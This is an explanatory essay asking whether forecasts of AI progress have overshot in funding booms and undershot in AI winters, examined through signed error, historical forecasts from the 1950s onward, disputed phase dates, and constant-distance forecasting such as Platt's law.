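# Do AI progress forecasts err differently in booms and funding winters?

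## AI forecasts, funding cycles and the direction of an error

A forecast of AI progress states what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and by when. Researchers have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and funding for AI and confidence in it have risen and fallen several times since then. Periods when they rose are called booms, and periods of several years when they fell are called AI winters. Many people who know this history believe that forecasters promise too much in booms and too little in winters. If they are right, a single figure for the accuracy of AI forecasts is misleading for both periods, because it averages opposite errors.

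Companies and investors put about $582 billion into AI in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Some heads of leading AI companies expect human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, within one to four years. A minister planning a retraining programme has to decide how far to trust these forecasts. If booms make forecasts too optimistic, she should plan for a later date. If forecasters err in the same way in booms and funding winters, she doesn't need to adjust for the market. If they have recently underestimated progress, planning for a later date would make her estimate less accurate.

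### Where forecasts come from

Most forecasts in this debate come from expert surveys, forecasting platforms and markets, or the people who build AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes how the surveys, platforms and markets work.

Survey organisers ask AI researchers for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year, and report the median answer. In a 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, by 2047. A survey one year earlier had produced 2060. The answers depend heavily on wording. When the 2023 organisers asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median moved to 2116. Respondents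 know the technology well, but none has a track record on this question because it has never been resolved.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect estimates from anyone who signs up, combine them into a community forecast and score the participants once the answer is known. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays out if the event happens, and its price serves as a probability. Both need a written rule for deciding whether the event has happened, and a rule that strangers can check is usually narrower than what people care about. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these narrower rules lead to earlier dates on platforms than in surveys. The Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence, a near-synonym for human-level AI, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, using criteria that are easier to meet than many common definitions.

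Statements by laboratories and companies follow no procedure. A founder names a year in an interview, or a professor writes one into a grant proposal, often without giving a probability and often with something to gain from being believed. Luck partly determines which of these statements survive. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) sorted a collection of 65 published forecasts and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He warned that the collectors may have gathered what was easy for them to find.

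### Measuring a miss and keeping its direction

An overshoot is a forecast of more or earlier progress than occurred, and an undershoot is a forecast of less or later progress. Signed error is the size of the miss, counted as positive for an overshoot and negative for an undershoot.

For a date, signed error is the actual year minus the forecast year. In a 1957 talk that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after that deadline, so the signed error is +30 years. For a score, it is the forecast minus the actual score, so a positive error still means the forecast overestimated progress. If someone expects the best system to answer 60 per cent of the questions on a test by December and it answers 75 per cent, the signed error is −15 points.

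The final error of a forecast date, unlike that of a forecast score, cannot be known until the event happens. If a forecaster names 2020 and the event has still not happened by 2026, the error is at least +6 years, and that minimum rises by one each year until the event happens.

Forecasts that come as probabilities usually get a Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where 1 stands for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

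Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who answers "50 per cent" to every question scores 0.25. Suppose that during a boom, a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance to a milestone that AI then fails to reach, which contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. During a slump, another forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance to a milestone that AI does reach, which contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The Brier score for the pair is 0.64, much worse than 0.25, but squaring removes the signs, so the score doesn't indicate that the errors went in opposite directions. The signed errors, +0.8 and −0.8, average to zero, which makes the forecasts look unbiased. A pooled score, one accuracy figure computed over forecasts from different phases, groups or kinds of question, can mislead in either way. Computing signed error separately for each phase avoids both problems,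 but it requires knowing which phase each forecast belongs to.

A forecast's issue date is when someone made it, and its target date is the time it is about. A forecast made in 1970 about 1978 was issued in a boom, but its target date falls, on most accounts, in a winter. The belief that forecasts err differently in booms and winters concerns the issue date.

### The phases and the money

No single funding series runs from the 1950s to the present. For the first four decades, the best figures cover US public funding, and many come from the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing. Since 2013, Stanford HAI has reported worldwide corporate investment, which includes mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private financing and public share offerings. The table lists figures from these two sources alongside the dates most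 often given for AI's funding cycles.

| Phase | Usual dates | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Early boom | 1956 to about 1973 | About a third of the $2.3 million a year of Project MAC, a computing project at MIT |
| First winter | 1974 to 1980 | No agreed total |
| Expert-systems boom | About 1980 to 1987 | US federal AI research: $106 million (1984), $257 million (1987) |
| Second winter | From 1987 to 1993, 2000 or 2010 | Information-sciences budget of the US defence research agency: $35 million (1991), $22 million (1996) |
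| Deep-learning boom | About 2012 to 2021 | Corporate investment: $14.6 billion (2013), $360.7 billion (2021) |
| Venture-capital dip | 2022 to 2023 | Corporate investment: $253.3 billion (2022), $201.0 billion (2023) |
| Present boom | 2024 onwards | Corporate investment: $253.0 billion (2024), $581.7 billion (2025) |

The early boom started with very little money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched the field. Large sums arrived after 1962, when the US defence research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), opened a computing office and became the main funder of American AI.

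The 1980s boom centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists to a narrow task such as diagnosing blood infections. Governments competed to fund the boom. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts Japan's Fifth Generation project and Britain's Alvey programme at $500 million each, and the European ESPRIT programme at $1.5 billion over five years. DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to its Strategic Computing programme. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

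Private money has paid for most of the boom in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, by Stanford HAI's count. A fall in funding in 1974 meant that officials at one or two agencies had changed their minds, whereas a fall today means that thousands of investors have, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with AI.

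Total corporate investment, for example, fell by 44 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Private financing, the part that includes venture capital, fell by only 28 per cent, from $145.4 billion to $104.3 billion. Mergers, minority stakes and share offerings account for about three-quarters of the total decline. The downturn therefore looks milder to an analyst who tracks private financing than to one who tracks the total.

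### Disputes over the dates

Historians disagree most about the first winter, and some of them deny that it happened.

The evidence for the British part of the story is fairly strong. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the Science Research Council, which had helped to pay for AI at Edinburgh, was worried by the early 1970s that the field was not delivering what it had promised. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to assess it. He submitted his report in 1972, the council published it in 1973, and the British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

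The evidence conflicts on how much DARPA cut AI funding in the United States in the 1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, remembered DARPA cutting contracts worth $2 million a year "to almost nothing". The National Research Council drew on published accounts and interviews with heads of AI centres, and concluded that DARPA's money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", though demand for interim reports and military usefulness grew. Both accounts could be true, since DARPA also moved funds out of robotics, and a researcher who lost his contract would remember a collapse even if total funding held steady. Yearly figures for DARPA's AI spending in the 1970s would help settle the question, but Muehlhauser, who read several histories of the field, did not try to compile them.

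Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field through these years, goes further than the National Research Council. In *Boomtimes*, a chapter of his 2009 history of AI, he calls roughly 1975 to 1985 boom years and says that the promise of applications kept overall funding up. That period covers the whole of the supposed winter. The historian Thomas Haigh agrees about the 1970s in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). He found that the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. He thinks the "first AI winter" label comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history. His count is good evidence of interest in AI but weaker evidence of funding, since joining a society costs little, and Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories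 may have suffered while the wider field grew.

Sources disagree about the dates of the second AI winter, though nobody seriously doubts that it happened. In January 2021 Wikipedia's *AI winter* dated it from 1987 to 1993, but by February 2024 the article had extended it to 2000. Haigh's column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes a two-decade slump and notes that mentions of AI in a large body of English text were still falling in 2010. The start date is also uncertain. US federal spending on AI research rose from $257 million in 1987 to $274 million in 1988, so a forecast from 1988 falls in a winter by Wikipedia's dates but in a boom by federal spending. Wikipedia dates the later surge in interest and funding from about 2012, while a Congressional Research Service report, reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *CRS report on artificial intelligence, China and acquisition* (2019), describes interest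 as exploding around 2010.

### When money, mood and progress part company

One difficulty is that "boom" and "winter" each refer to the amount of funding, the mood of the press and the public, and the pace of technical progress. These often move together, but not always.

In the 1990s the mood around AI was poor, and DARPA's information-sciences budget shrank by more than a third in five years. Yet the number of AI-related patents issued each year in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, by the National Research Council's count, although looser rules on patenting algorithms explain some of the increase. Total federal funding for computer science grew from under $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, a period that includes both supposed AI winters. Haigh points out that South Korea's AI funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, during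 the American bust.

Different AI techniques also rise and decline at different times. American funding for machine translation dried up after a damning official report in 1966, in the middle of what most histories treat as a golden age. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, make the same point about a later period. They took sixteen published charts of AI's history and rescaled each one so that its highest point became +10 and its lowest −10. The charts show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, although research on the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by reasoning programs, flourished for much of that time. Their method is a flawed way to measure winters, because it gives every chart a trough of −10, however shallow the original author drew it. But it does capture how people remember the period, and that memory leaves out the Semantic Web research.

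The recent dip shows the same separation in reverse, because investment slumped while public excitement and the technology did not. Investment fell in 2022 and again in 2023. Around the same time, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and the best models' accuracy on a widely used multiple-choice exam rose from about 44 per cent in 2020 to over 86 per cent by 2024, according to Sarma and colleagues.

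### The trouble with naming phases afterwards

Uncertain dates are a more serious problem here than in other historical studies, because the people who named the phases already knew how the forecasts had turned out.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen define an AI winter as a period of reduced funding, interest and progress, "typically following unmet expectations". That is a fair account of how people use the term, but it partly defines winters by forecasting errors. If a historian starts a winter at the point where promises visibly failed, the forecasts just before it will look too optimistic almost by definition. Likewise, forecasts made just before a surprising success will look too pessimistic if that success is used to mark the winter's end. An analyst could therefore find the expected pattern even if money had no effect on anyone's judgement.

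The boundaries between booms and downturns are also open to choice, and there are so few early surveys that moving one from one period to another can change the result. The earliest known expert survey on human-level AI, for example, dates from 1972. It falls in the early boom if that boom lasted until 1973, but in a downturn if the downturn began with the loss of machine translation funding in 1966 or with the 1969 law that restricted the US military to research of direct military use.

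People living through a funding phase cannot know when it will end, either. The term "AI winter" dates from 1984, near the height of the expert-systems boom, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion with a worst case in which every start-up failed and research money vanished. He called it unlikely. Federal AI funding kept rising for four more years, and then much of what he had described happened. Someone weighing a forecast in 1984 could have known that money was plentiful, but not that the year would later be classed as late in the boom.

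A fairer test would assign each forecast to a boom or a slump using only information that was public when it was issued, such as whether AI investment had fallen in the latest full year. This would remove the hindsight but produce some odd results. The 2023 survey would count as a forecast from a slump, even though researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved thirteen years earlier.

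## The case that booms bring overshooting and winters undershooting

The strongest version of the view that AI forecasts follow funding explains how booms and winters cause forecasting errors. A surprising success brings funding and excitement. Researchers extrapolate from it and compete for the new money with bigger promises, and journalists report the biggest ones. When the promises publicly fail, the researchers who stay in the field become cautious, and they stay cautious for so long that they don't foresee the next real advance. Anyone who accepts this account should expect forecasts to overshoot in booms and undershoot in winters, and should adjust boom forecasts to later dates and winter forecasts to earlier ones.

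### Why forecasts might follow the money

Machine translation offers a well-documented case of extrapolation from a first success. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a system with a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules for operations such as reversing two words or choosing between two English equivalents. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might be translating in "important functional areas of several languages" within five years, perhaps three.

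The demonstration was misleading because its designers had chosen the sentences. ALPAC (1966), a committee that the American sponsors of machine translation had set up to review the field, compared the 1954 output with four newer systems' translations of an ordinary Russian article on space biology. The 1954 sentences were easier to read, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

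By 1982 a *Fortune* writer, whom Muehlhauser quotes, was using "first-step fallacy" for the belief that anyone who gets a simple program to work is already on the way to a machine with useful, real-world intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, gave a more specific explanation in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Every now and then, he wrote, a researcher invents a general scheme for solving problems and comes to believe that any kind of knowledge will fit into it. He traced some of the field's dated predictions to that belief and thought they failed because the schemes were less general than their inventors supposed.

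Journalists then choose among the claims. Most of the roughly 60 sentences in the 1954 demonstration concerned organic chemistry, but journalists preferred the 20 or so on subjects such as military courts and the transmission of thought. Researchers also do some of the selecting. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no hint of when human-level AI might arrive, and he thinks sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write down a date.

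Competition for funds fits the account less well. Lighthill (1973), in *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, the report that preceded the British cuts, observed that scientists who depend on military agencies often "close their ranks" and avoid disagreeing in public, hoping for a larger total budget. That would keep sceptics quiet while money was plentiful. But Patrick Winston, then head of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was hard to get. If he was right, competition for funds would make forecasts too early in winters as well as booms.

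That leaves caution after public failure as the main source of undershoots. Lighthill described a field embarrassed by predictions that had gone further than most of its members believed. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, found that some older researchers warned younger colleagues against overclaiming when AI revived in the early 1980s. At the 1984 panel where McDermott imagined an "AI winter", he spoke of "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. But 1984 was a boom year, and the veterans were still cautious because they remembered the 1960s. A forecaster's caution may therefore depend more on how long she has been in the field than on whether she is speaking in a boom or a winter.

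### Promises from the early boom

Dostert's forecast failed. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed human editors, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. ALPAC also cited a physics reading test in which people who read unedited machine output were 21 per cent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. The committee concluded that no machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect". A year later Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects.

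Simon's chess forecast, which missed by 30 years, was one of four that he and his colleague Allen Newell prepared for a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. In the published talk, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they also predicted that within ten years computers would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or qualitative statements.

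Their evidence was a handful of programs, which they described in passages reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020). One program found proofs of mathematical theorems, another learned to tell two letters apart, and a third played a fair game of checkers. The speakers warned that successful examples were "still very few", but then gave dates for their predictions.

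Of the talk's four forecasts, only the one about chess can be scored clearly, and it missed by 30 years. The others came without rules for judging them. In an e-mail exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology", without explaining how the chess miss fitted that description, and said he would make them again in the same position.

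The British mathematician I. J. Good made several dated forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. In 1970 he put that machine at about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, his central date moved from 1978 to 1994. On most accounts AI still had plenty of money then, so he was apparently responding to slow progress rather than to a funding winter.

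Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. If a generation is 30 years, his forecast was for 1997. The table gives signed errors for the forecasts from this period that name or imply a date.

| Forecast | Date | Signed error by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: machine translation in important fields | 1959 at the latest | At least +7 years |
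| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer as world chess champion | 1967 | +30 years |
| Good, 1962: an intelligence explosion | 1978 | At least +48 years |
| Minsky, 1967: few parts of intellect beyond machines | About 1997 | +25 years or more |
| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine | 2004 at the latest | At least +22 years |

Two more famous overshoots are missing from the table because Muehlhauser went back to the originals and found problems with both.

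In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it. The journalist, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later recalled agreeing at the time with McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser found dates from 1981, so it is weak evidence of what Minsky thought in 1970. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count as evidence, but Minsky's 1967 sentence still counts because he wrote it himself.

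The other case is Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that it comes from a passage about the division of labour. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or face-to-face service, and in some kinds of problem solving, so his picture of the 1980 economy was less extravagant than the quotation alone suggests. But he still thought machines would be *able* to do all the work, even where it made economic sense to employ people, and in 1980 they were not able to.

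The boom's famous overshoots mostly hold up, but it is less clear how typical they were. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that over the next ten or twenty years he expected remarkable advances from rule-of-thumb programming but nothing very spectacular from simulated nerve networks. He thought machines that could outsmart people were "a long way in the future". In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an estimate that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980, and he added that it could take far longer. At a discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to make John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who was chairing ALPAC five years later, more optimistic. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Shannon, Licklider and Pierce were all speaking during the boom, and all were closer to the truth than Simon or Minsky.

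Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, doubt that someone at the time could have known whom to believe. They argue that, by any reasonable measure, the field's founders should have been far more reliable than an outsider like the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI's methods in 1965 and turned out to be largely right. Muehlhauser is more hopeful. He thinks that with fewer than 15 hours of study he might well have believed Simon and Minsky, but that with more than 40 he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He is guessing, and he concedes that he can't read Dreyfus without hindsight.

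### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Forecasters in the 1980s boom also made large promises, but mostly about products. Expert systems were already earning money. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, one program that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemicals company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Enthusiasts expected a program that would pool the knowledge of several medical specialists and outperform any doctor, and another that would gather information from many sources and draw its own conclusions.

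Many people close to the field didn't believe them. In 1984 the same *Fortune* writer judged that such systems were "almost certainly" years and years away, and reported that Minsky thought much of the technology was 20 years old and had merely become affordable. Similarly, Simon said in *Creative Computing* (1983) that many AI schemes had become cost-effective only in the previous five or ten years, as computing got cheaper. This was far more modest than his claims in 1957.

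In 1981, Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. In August 1992, a year after the ten years were up, researchers met at a US workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most of them agreed that computers were still ten to forty years from matching the brain in raw hardware, according to Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. If "intelligent" meant anything like human intelligence, the plan was a large overshoot. But the project also covered chip design and human-computer interaction, and it could have made useful progress on those without coming near a thinking machine.

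Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial systems, and the evidence supports him. Crevier, for example, remembered reading at the time that broad AI might still be many years off but that programs capturing one expert's decisions were coming soon. The second boom therefore can't confirm what the first seems to show about human-level AI, though it may well show that people oversell products in a boom. Measuring how much they oversell would require dated product forecasts from the period, and Muehlhauser's collection has none.

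### Forecasts from the lean years

Lighthill's report is the best-known piece of AI pessimism, although he wrote it in 1972, before the first winter is usually said to have begun. He refused to look beyond 2000 because he considered speculation about later years too uncertain to guide research decisions. Within that limit, the judgements he tied to dates were good. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems, able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge, in the 20th century, and nobody built one in that time. He thought the 1970s were the wrong decade to start work on teaching programs that could converse with pupils. He also expected AI to split into specialised areas, each closer to its own field of application than to the others. Four decades later, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and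 Bostrom (2016) described most AI research as focused on specific scientific and engineering problems.

His undated claims held up less well. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach". He doubted that translation programs would ever be versatile enough to have commercial value, and he thought programs could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. Computers now routinely do what he doubted they could. His remarks were mainly about the methods of 1972, but a reader who took them as forecasts would have greatly underestimated later progress.

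The letters Lighthill received show that being in a boom or a winter did little to determine how forecasts erred. In the same year, "able and respected scientists" wrote to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Their forecasts overshot by decades.

Also in 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. In the version that Muehlhauser gives, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said later. (Müller and Bostrom print smaller figures as percentages, but these add up to only 62, so they are probably head counts. Converted into shares, they come to 29, 31 and 40 per cent.)

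The 20-year limit passed in 1992 and the 50-year limit in 2022, and no computer had reached adult human level by either date. Roughly 59 per cent of the respondents therefore overshot, including the median respondent. The other 42 per cent were right that it would take more than 50 years. As a group, Michie's respondents were more cautious than Minsky, but not too cautious. If 1972 counts as part of a downturn, their answers are evidence against the idea that downturns bring undershooting.

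The best evidence for that idea comes from Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. Programs in the 1990s played it poorly. In the summer of 1997, shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. If Hut's forecast was 2097, its signed error is −81 years, larger in magnitude than any of the overshoots in the table. But Hut was a Go enthusiast from another science, and newspapers selected striking quotations in 1997 as much as in 1954. Also, 1997 falls in the second winter only if that winter is dated as lasting past 1993.

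A larger group voted in 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College on the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched the field. The audience included prominent AI researchers, all the living participants of the original workshop, and graduate students with DARPA funding. The organisers asked when machines would first be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller and Bostrom obtained and published the results. Of 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 "never". Only nine expected it within 25 years.

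These votes may turn out to be a huge undershoot, but nobody can score them yet. The people who chose "more than 50 years" will have been too cautious if such a machine arrives before 2056, and some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI decades before then. The "never" votes can't be confirmed, but they will be wrong if such a machine is ever built.

The wording also makes the voters look gloomier than they may have been, because simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a much harder standard than doing most jobs. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2040, and only 4 per cent said that the chance would never reach 50 per cent. Enthusiasts for human-level AI made up a large part of that sample. But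 among the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI authors, the median was 2050, still within the 50 years that four-fifths of the Dartmouth voters had ruled out. Some of the difference may come from a change of mood as the deep-learning boom began, but a fall in "never" answers from 41 to 4 per cent in six or seven years is easier to explain by the change of question.

### Bold forecasts from a winter

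If winters made forecasters too cautious, the record should contain forecasts from those years with dates that were too late. But it contains hardly any dated forecasts of human-level AI from those years. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, a period that includes a boom as well as parts of both winters. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. In all three, they estimated the computing power of the human brain and projected the growth of computer power until it reached that level.

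The scarcity of forecasts during the winters is some evidence of caution. Muehlhauser thinks that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. But forecasts that were never made can't show that winter forecasts tended to be too late, which would be the reason to adjust them to earlier dates. Muehlhauser also found several forecasts that the collectors had missed, so the scarcity may partly reflect an incomplete search.

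Moravec's forecast was bold for its time, but it is not a clear example of the opposite pattern, a winter forecast that overshot, though it is sometimes proposed as one. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, as Vinge reports it, Moravec estimated that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Most participants at the 1992 workshop agreed with him, and counted from that year, the range is 2002 to 2032. Whether computers have already reached that point depends on how much computing the brain does, and the participants disagreed widely about this. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Even matching hardware would not be human-level AI, because someone would still have to work out the software.

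Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, went further at a symposium in March 1993, a winter year by all the usual datings. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". He knew that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and he gave calendar years so that his forecast would not shift with the date of reading. His range has four years left. In the abstract of the same paper, however, he expected the technological means to create such intelligence within thirty years. That forecast was at least somewhat early, because 2023 passed without them. Vinge's prediction counts as on time or as a modest overshoot, depending on which statement one uses, but not as an undershoot.

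Vinge and Moravec both relied largely on the growth of computing power, which continued while AI funding fell. A forecaster who uses such a trend has little reason to become more pessimistic in a winter. If forecasts do overshoot in booms and undershoot in winters, the pattern should be strongest among people who judge by how their own research is going.

### How much of the view survives

The overshoots of 1954 to 1970 are large, and most of them are in the forecasters' own words. They are a good reason to distrust a confident date from the founder of a new field. But they don't show that funding caused the error, because the early boom was also the first attempt to build intelligent machines, and forecasters had no earlier failures to learn from. The 1980s offer a partial test, since funding and excitement returned when the field was no longer new. Bold dates for human-level AI did not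 return, and Winston, McDermott and Minsky all warned against excessive expectations in the middle of that boom. Inexperience explains this difference between the two booms better than funding does.

The claim that winters bring undershooting is much weaker. Hut's remark about Go was a very large undershoot, and the AI@50 votes may become another. But Lighthill's judgements were sound where he gave dates. Most of Michie's respondents were too optimistic, and the boldest forecast of the early 1990s was made in the middle of a winter. This evidence doesn't justify moving a forecast to an earlier date merely because it was made in a winter.

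Good's forecasts also suggest a simpler explanation than funding, which is that he tended to name a date roughly 20 years away. His date was about 20 years away in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970.

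## The case that forecasters name the same distance in every phase

Good's forecasts are an example of constant-distance forecasting, which means placing an event the same number of years ahead whenever someone asks. If most forecasters do this, their errors don't depend on booms and winters. People who give the same distance for decades will predict the event too early at first and too late at the end.

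Charles Platt observed that forecasts of transformative AI tend to fall about thirty years after the day someone makes them, a pattern known as Platt's law. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests why forecasters choose that distance. Thirty years is far enough away that nobody will ask which current research will produce the result, and near enough that the forecaster doesn't have to name an insuperable obstacle. Many listeners will live to see the date, but the forecaster will probably have retired. If he is right, forecasters use a date mainly to express an attitude such as "hard, but not impossible", and they can express it with the same number of years in 2022 as in 2016.

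A sensible forecaster could also behave this way. Suppose she thinks human-level AI has a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already arrived. Her median date is then about 23 years away. If ten years pass without it and she learns nothing that changes the 3 per cent, her median date is still about 23 years away. The research group AI Impacts makes the same point in general terms in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, and concludes that unchanging distances are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they seem.

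### How one habit produces both errors

Let *t* be the year someone issues a forecast, *k* the number of years ahead she places the event, and *T* the year it happens. She names the year *t* + *k*, so her signed error is:

signed error = *T* − (*t* + *k*) = (*T* − *k*) − *t*

The error is positive, an overshoot, for every forecast issued before the year *T* − *k*, zero in that year, and negative afterwards. Each year the forecaster waits lowers the error by one year. The formula has no term for funding or mood.

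Suppose, purely for illustration, that everyone always says "twenty years" and that human-level AI arrives in 2035. The errors change sign in 2015.

| Issue year | Phase | Year named | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Early boom | 1985 | +50 years |
| 1985 | Expert-systems boom | 2005 | +30 years |
| 1990 | Second winter | 2010 | +25 years |
| 2015 | Deep-learning boom | 2035 | 0 |
| 2025 | Present boom | 2045 | −10 years |

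The forecasts from 1965 and 2025 both come from booms, but the first overshot hugely and the second undershot. The winter forecast also overshot. Forecasters named the same distance throughout, but an analyst who compared the 1960s with the 2020s might conclude that they had grown more cautious.

Mood could still affect *k*. If forecasters said "fifteen years" in booms and "thirty years" in winters, the 1985 forecast would name 2000 and the 1990 forecast 2020. Their errors would be +35 and +15 years. Both are overshoots, even though the winter forecaster named twice the distance. The direction of an error is therefore a poor guide to the effect of mood, unless the event falls between the two dates. Comparing the distances themselves is better, and it can be done before *T*. If booms make forecasters optimistic, the distances should be shorter in booms than in winters.

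### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet column

The best-known attempt to measure the distances is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It uses a database of 257 AI predictions from the 1950s onwards, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the named year if the predictor gave it a 50 per cent chance.

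Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about the dates people predict for AI. According to one, people predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The data didn't support it. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death.

The other theory, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, did better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 per cent). They called this "weak evidence" that experts prefer that range. That description seems right, since about two-thirds of the predictions lay outside the range and gaps of fifty years between experts were common.

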